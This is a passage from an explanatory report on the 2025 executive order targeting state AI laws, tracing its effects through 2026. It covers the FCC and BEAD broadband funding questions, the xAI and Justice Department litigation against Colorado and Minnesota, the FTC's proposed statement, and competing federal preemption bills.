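Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a group that promotes an open internet, replied that it "isn't even a close call". AI is not a telecommunications service, and under current law neither is the broadband network that carries it. Spiwak, in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?*, wants a single national framework for AI but considers the FCC "highly unlikely" to succeed. He explains that Congress itself, in section 332, stopped states from regulating the entry and prices of mobile services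 but let them regulate other terms. The FCC only rules on states' requests to regulate prices again. He also notes that the FCC classified broadband as an "information service" to free it from regulation, but several courts held that this took away much of the agency's power to stop states from regulating it.

Carr has a better argument for AI used inside telephone networks. In a separate inquiry, the FCC asked whether state AI laws were effectively prohibiting wireline telecommunications services as those services came to use AI more. A finding on that question would not apply to SB 53. Bullock knew of no statute that would let the FCC make a disclosure standard for AI models mandatory.

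### Conditions on federal money

Colorado's broadband grant shows how much a state could lose. In 2023 the federal government allocated the state $826.5 million from BEAD. In June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, changed the rules to favour cheaper bids. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Colorado, Wyoming Clear NIST Approval on BEAD Plans*, 70% of eligible locations would have received fibre under unofficial results from the earlier bidding. After new bidding the share was nearly 48%, with most of the rest getting satellite.

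NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Colorado Overview* (2026) puts the federal cost of the new plan at $420.6 million for 96,065 locations, or $4,378 each. The remainder is therefore:

$826.5 million − $420.6 million = $405.9 million

This is 49% of the allocation and about 2% of the roughly $21 billion left over nationally. It is the most Colorado could lose under section 5(a), which does not put the money for the planned connections at risk. The figures date from 1 December 2025, before final federal approval of the plan. That month Colorado's congressional delegation (2025) asked NTIA to let the state spend the remainder on more network infrastructure.

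The legal objection to withholding this money is that Congress divided it among the states by formula and did not let NTIA hold it back for unrelated purposes. An article in Lawfare notes that the BEAD statute never mentions AI, and argues that courts require clear permission from Congress before an agency uses a grant to reshape state policy. The administration responds in the order, which requires the notice to describe how "a fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens BEAD networks and the AI applications that depend on them. Bullock found this hard to take seriously because AI transparency rules would hardly affect the laying of cable.

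States also had a recent precedent from November 2025, when a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Transportation Department's attempt to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. The court found that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

A BEAD case would be harder for states to win. Congress exempted NTIA's decisions on the program from the law that bans arbitrary agency action, and under the BEAD statute a court can overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to argue that this limit doesn't cover claims that NTIA exceeded its powers, an argument courts accept only in narrow circumstances. Even a state that won might wait years for its money. This makes the funding threat more effective than its legal basis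 suggests, and Bullock considered it the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation.

The other discretionary grants involve far more money. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and agencies have discretion over more than a quarter of it. Agencies probably cannot attach an AI condition to most of these grants, because Congress created them for other purposes. But some statutes let an agency refuse a grant for almost any reason, so each program needs its own legal analysis.

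### First reactions

Governor DeSantis of Florida wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", Government Technology reported. On 19 December, a bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general told the FCC that it had no authority to preempt state AI laws, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* (2025). The same day, the lawyers VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) wrote in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* that they saw no sign of states backing down.

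Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, said that AI companies were "operating with impunity" while every other industry had to meet safety rules. James Steyer of Common Sense Media noted that some of the strongest federal consumer protections, such as seat belt requirements, had started as state laws. Not all civil-liberties groups defended the state laws. The free-speech group FIRE had argued months earlier, in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, that rules forcing people to disclose their use of AI would likely face serious constitutional problems.

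The AI industry had reason to welcome the order, whose main constitutional argument Andreessen Horowitz had promoted, but the broadband condition could hurt companies that build AI infrastructure. Louisiana's Republican governor, Jeff Landry, had proposed spending his state's leftover BEAD money on AI facilities and training. In Fierce Network's *BEAD money still tied to Trump's new AI order*, New Street Research analyst Blair Levin said other states probably had similar plans, and that a dispute over the money could "slow, rather than accelerate" the construction the industry wanted.

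## What the order had produced by December 2026

Only the Justice Department met its deadline. On 9 January 2026, a day early, the attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force in a memo that mostly repeated the order's wording. In November, Dille (2026) described a different task force in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

Three other items were due on 11 March. In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous state laws or its notice on broadband money, and that the FTC had not issued its statement on truthful outputs. An FTC spokesman wrote that the statement would come out "very soon".

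Commerce's delay held up the most other parts of the order, since the broadband condition and the FCC's deadline both depend on its list. On 22 June Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote on the Washington Legal Foundation's blog that both Commerce documents were still missing. There is little sign that either has appeared since. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), which reviewed the year's federal moves on 29 November, mentions neither a list nor a notice.

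| Instruction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce list of onerous laws | 11 March | Unpublished on 22 June, with no sign of it since |
| Notice on broadband money | 11 March | Unpublished on 22 June, with no sign of it since |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Deadline had not started by 22 June |
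| FTC statement on truthful outputs | 11 March | Proposed on 1 July, still not final on 29 November |
| AI conditions on other grants | None | No reported result |
| Legislative recommendation | None | Published on 20 March |

Axios attributed the delays to the difficulty of writing novel policies that would survive in court. The delays may also have helped the administration, because states could challenge a published notice and legislators could use a published list to see which laws were safe. Without either document, Colorado could not be sure whether its $405.9 million in leftover broadband money was at risk.

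### The Colorado case

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in federal court on 9 April to stop the state from enforcing its AI Act, which was due to take effect in June. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with its own complaint.

The department relied on the constitutional right to equal protection, which limits a government's power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. It objected in part to the act's exemption for AI systems used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department argued that the exemption authorised intentional differences in treatment without the justification the Constitution requires. An employer could, for example, use AI to favour applicants from one racial group and still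 comply with the act.

This argument avoids the problems of a dormant Commerce Clause claim because it does not depend on what the act costs companies in other states. But equal protection binds governments, not private employers, so the department had to argue that Colorado was responsible for choices that companies would make. A court that accepted only the point about the exemption might also have struck out the exemption and left the rest of the act in force.

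Officials described the case in broader terms. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quoted Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, as saying that states may not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology". Sacks wrote that models should not have to "alter truthful output", the theory Trump had assigned to the FTC.

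On the day the department intervened, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement. Because the state had already agreed to the pause and the court did not decide whether the act was constitutional, Jung is generous in calling this the task force's first win. It is also unclear how much the task force contributed. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the department's press statement did not mention the task force.

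The court never ruled on the merits. On 14 May Governor Polis signed a narrower replacement law that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements" from the old one.

The case also shows how much the department benefits from partnering with a company, which can establish standing more easily. Jung expects the department to have a harder time in suits it brings alone. He adds that each suit can challenge only one law.

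### How far the order explains the repeal

Colorado's leaders had been trying to revise the act since 2024, and because they had postponed it to June 2026, they would have faced a decision that spring even if Trump had never signed the order. The order may not have been decisive, then, even though Polis signed the replacement 20 days after the Justice Department intervened.

The Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that legislators in other states had also stepped back from broad bills of this kind, including ones that would have held developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or derailed them.

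The federal intervention probably affected how quickly Colorado replaced the act and on what terms. It raised the chance that Colorado would lose in court, and the pause in enforcement removed the risk that companies would have to comply with the old act while legislators worked on a new one. xAI's suit would have created some of that pressure by itself. Local opposition better explains why Colorado gave up the act, but the order may help explain why the legislature succeeded in 2026 after failing in 2025.

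### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

The department's next known filing concerned a much more popular law, Minnesota's ban on AI tools that turn an ordinary photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image. The state House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate passed it 65 to 0 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*, 2026). Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August.

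The law applies to whoever owns or controls the website, app or software, and sets penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates images, sued on 27 July. It said the law violated the First Amendment and could make a company liable even if it neither knew about nor intended the result. xAI said it already forbids users from making such images and has safeguards against them.

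On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the case over Minnesota's nudify ban, giving its views without becoming a party. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the department took no side on whether the judge should block the law. The department argued that the ban reached further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. This was a more cautious step than in Colorado, where the department had filed its own complaint.

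Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue after the governor signed it, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He also found no irreparable harm and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold on 2 October while the lawsuit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

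The appeals court's order is a setback for Minnesota, but it does little to support the executive order's legal theories. xAI's claim rests on free speech, so a final victory would not settle whether federal law preempts state AI laws. The department's filing matters more as evidence of which laws the administration will oppose. Minnesota defends the ban partly as a response to AI-generated child sexual abuse material, so the filing casts doubt on some conservatives' prediction that officials would leave child-safety laws alone.

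### The FTC's proposed statement

On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to ask for public comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. The statement develops the order's theory that some state laws force companies to deceive their customers.

The theory starts with a state law that penalises unequal results. Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay, and its accurate predictions differ between two groups. To avoid liability, the developer might adjust the model until the predictions match. The bank would then rely on less accurate predictions, believing they were the model's best estimates. By misleading the bank, the developer would break the FTC Act to comply with state law. On this reasoning, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

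The words "to the extent" leave much room for state law. If the developer tells the bank about the adjustment, it does not mislead the bank and can obey both laws. The FTC would have to identify a law that leaves companies no honest way to comply.

EPIC made a more basic objection in its comments on 31 July, writing that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". At most, a final statement could help a company persuade a judge that the FTC Act conflicts with a state law.

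The proposal also came after Colorado had repealed the law it used as its main example, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Illinois may now be a more relevant target, because its law against discriminatory uses of AI by employers took effect on 1 January 2026. But because that law regulates employers, the FTC would have to explain how an employer deceives anyone by avoiding discriminatory results.

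Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed on 29 November, more than eight months after the deadline.

### State legislation in 2026

The White House also tried to influence state bills before they became law. In its April report on the missed deadlines, Axios wrote that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked. It described the calls to legislators as a "whack-a-mole" approach used in place of a federal policy. Axios did not name a bill that changed because of a call, so the effect is hard to judge. The focus on Republican-led states fits Bullock's expectation that they would be easier to deter. Governors and legislators there have more to lose from a quarrel with Trump than those in California.

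Many states kept regulating AI despite the order. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which imposes safety duties on large AI developers, about a week after Trump signed the order. Connecticut enacted laws on AI and privacy, according to Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch*. By June, the Associated Press found that states were increasingly defying Trump's warning, with bills on chatbots used by children, employers' use of AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. A 1 December report by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, also described expanding state regulation and interest from both parties (CCIA, 2026).

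The shift to narrower laws makes the order's effect harder to assess. Federal pressure may have caused the shift, but the retreat from broad bills had begun with governors' vetoes before December 2025. Narrower bills also tend to attract more votes, as Minnesota's did, and a law against fake nude images is politically harder for the administration to oppose than one about algorithmic discrimination.

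On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general wrote to the leaders of both chambers of Congress, citing recent incidents involving AI. They wanted Congress to pass rules quickly without preempting the states' ability to oversee the industry, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, added that state attorneys general should have full authority to enforce the federal rules.

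### The return to Congress

The White House published its legislative recommendation, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, on 20 March. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". It was four pages long and closer to a list of priorities than to a bill. Axios doubted that Republicans could fit all of it into one bill that would also win Democratic votes.

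Members of Congress proposed different forms of preemption. Senator Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released a draft in March that would override state laws only where they conflicted with its own provisions. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell took a less direct approach, with a bill that would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung argues that agencies could then occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so preempt state laws by implication. This seems doubtful, since courts infer that kind of preemption from pervasive federal regulation, and these practices would be voluntary.

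On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

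The draft included federal rules, the lack of which had been the main objection to the 2025 moratorium, and its freeze was seven years shorter. It was also narrower, because states could still apply their general laws and regulate how people offer, distribute or use AI systems. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have been at risk because they apply to the developers of large models. Minnesota's ban would probably have survived, since it concerns what users can do with a finished product.

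Even so, the draft met opposition. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and one of its co-chairs, the North Carolina Democrat Valerie Foushee, rejected any preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The AI company Anthropic wanted courts to read preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states.

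Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), leaves more to the states. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors, and control over their own purchases. The bill therefore would not cover much of what the administration disliked about Colorado's original act. SB 53 would remain vulnerable to preemption because its main subject is transparency about risk.

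Trahan proposed a further change on 19 November. In her section-by-section summary, she calls for floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force and which California's attorney general had requested a year earlier. Courts would find it hard to tell which law was more protective if, for example, a state required more frequent audits than the federal law but applied them to fewer developers.

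Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which strengthens Trahan's position. Before then, supporters of broader preemption have another chance with the 2027 defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version the House had passed by mid-October with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The two chambers still had to agree on a single text, and Scalise had tried to add his clause at that stage the year before.
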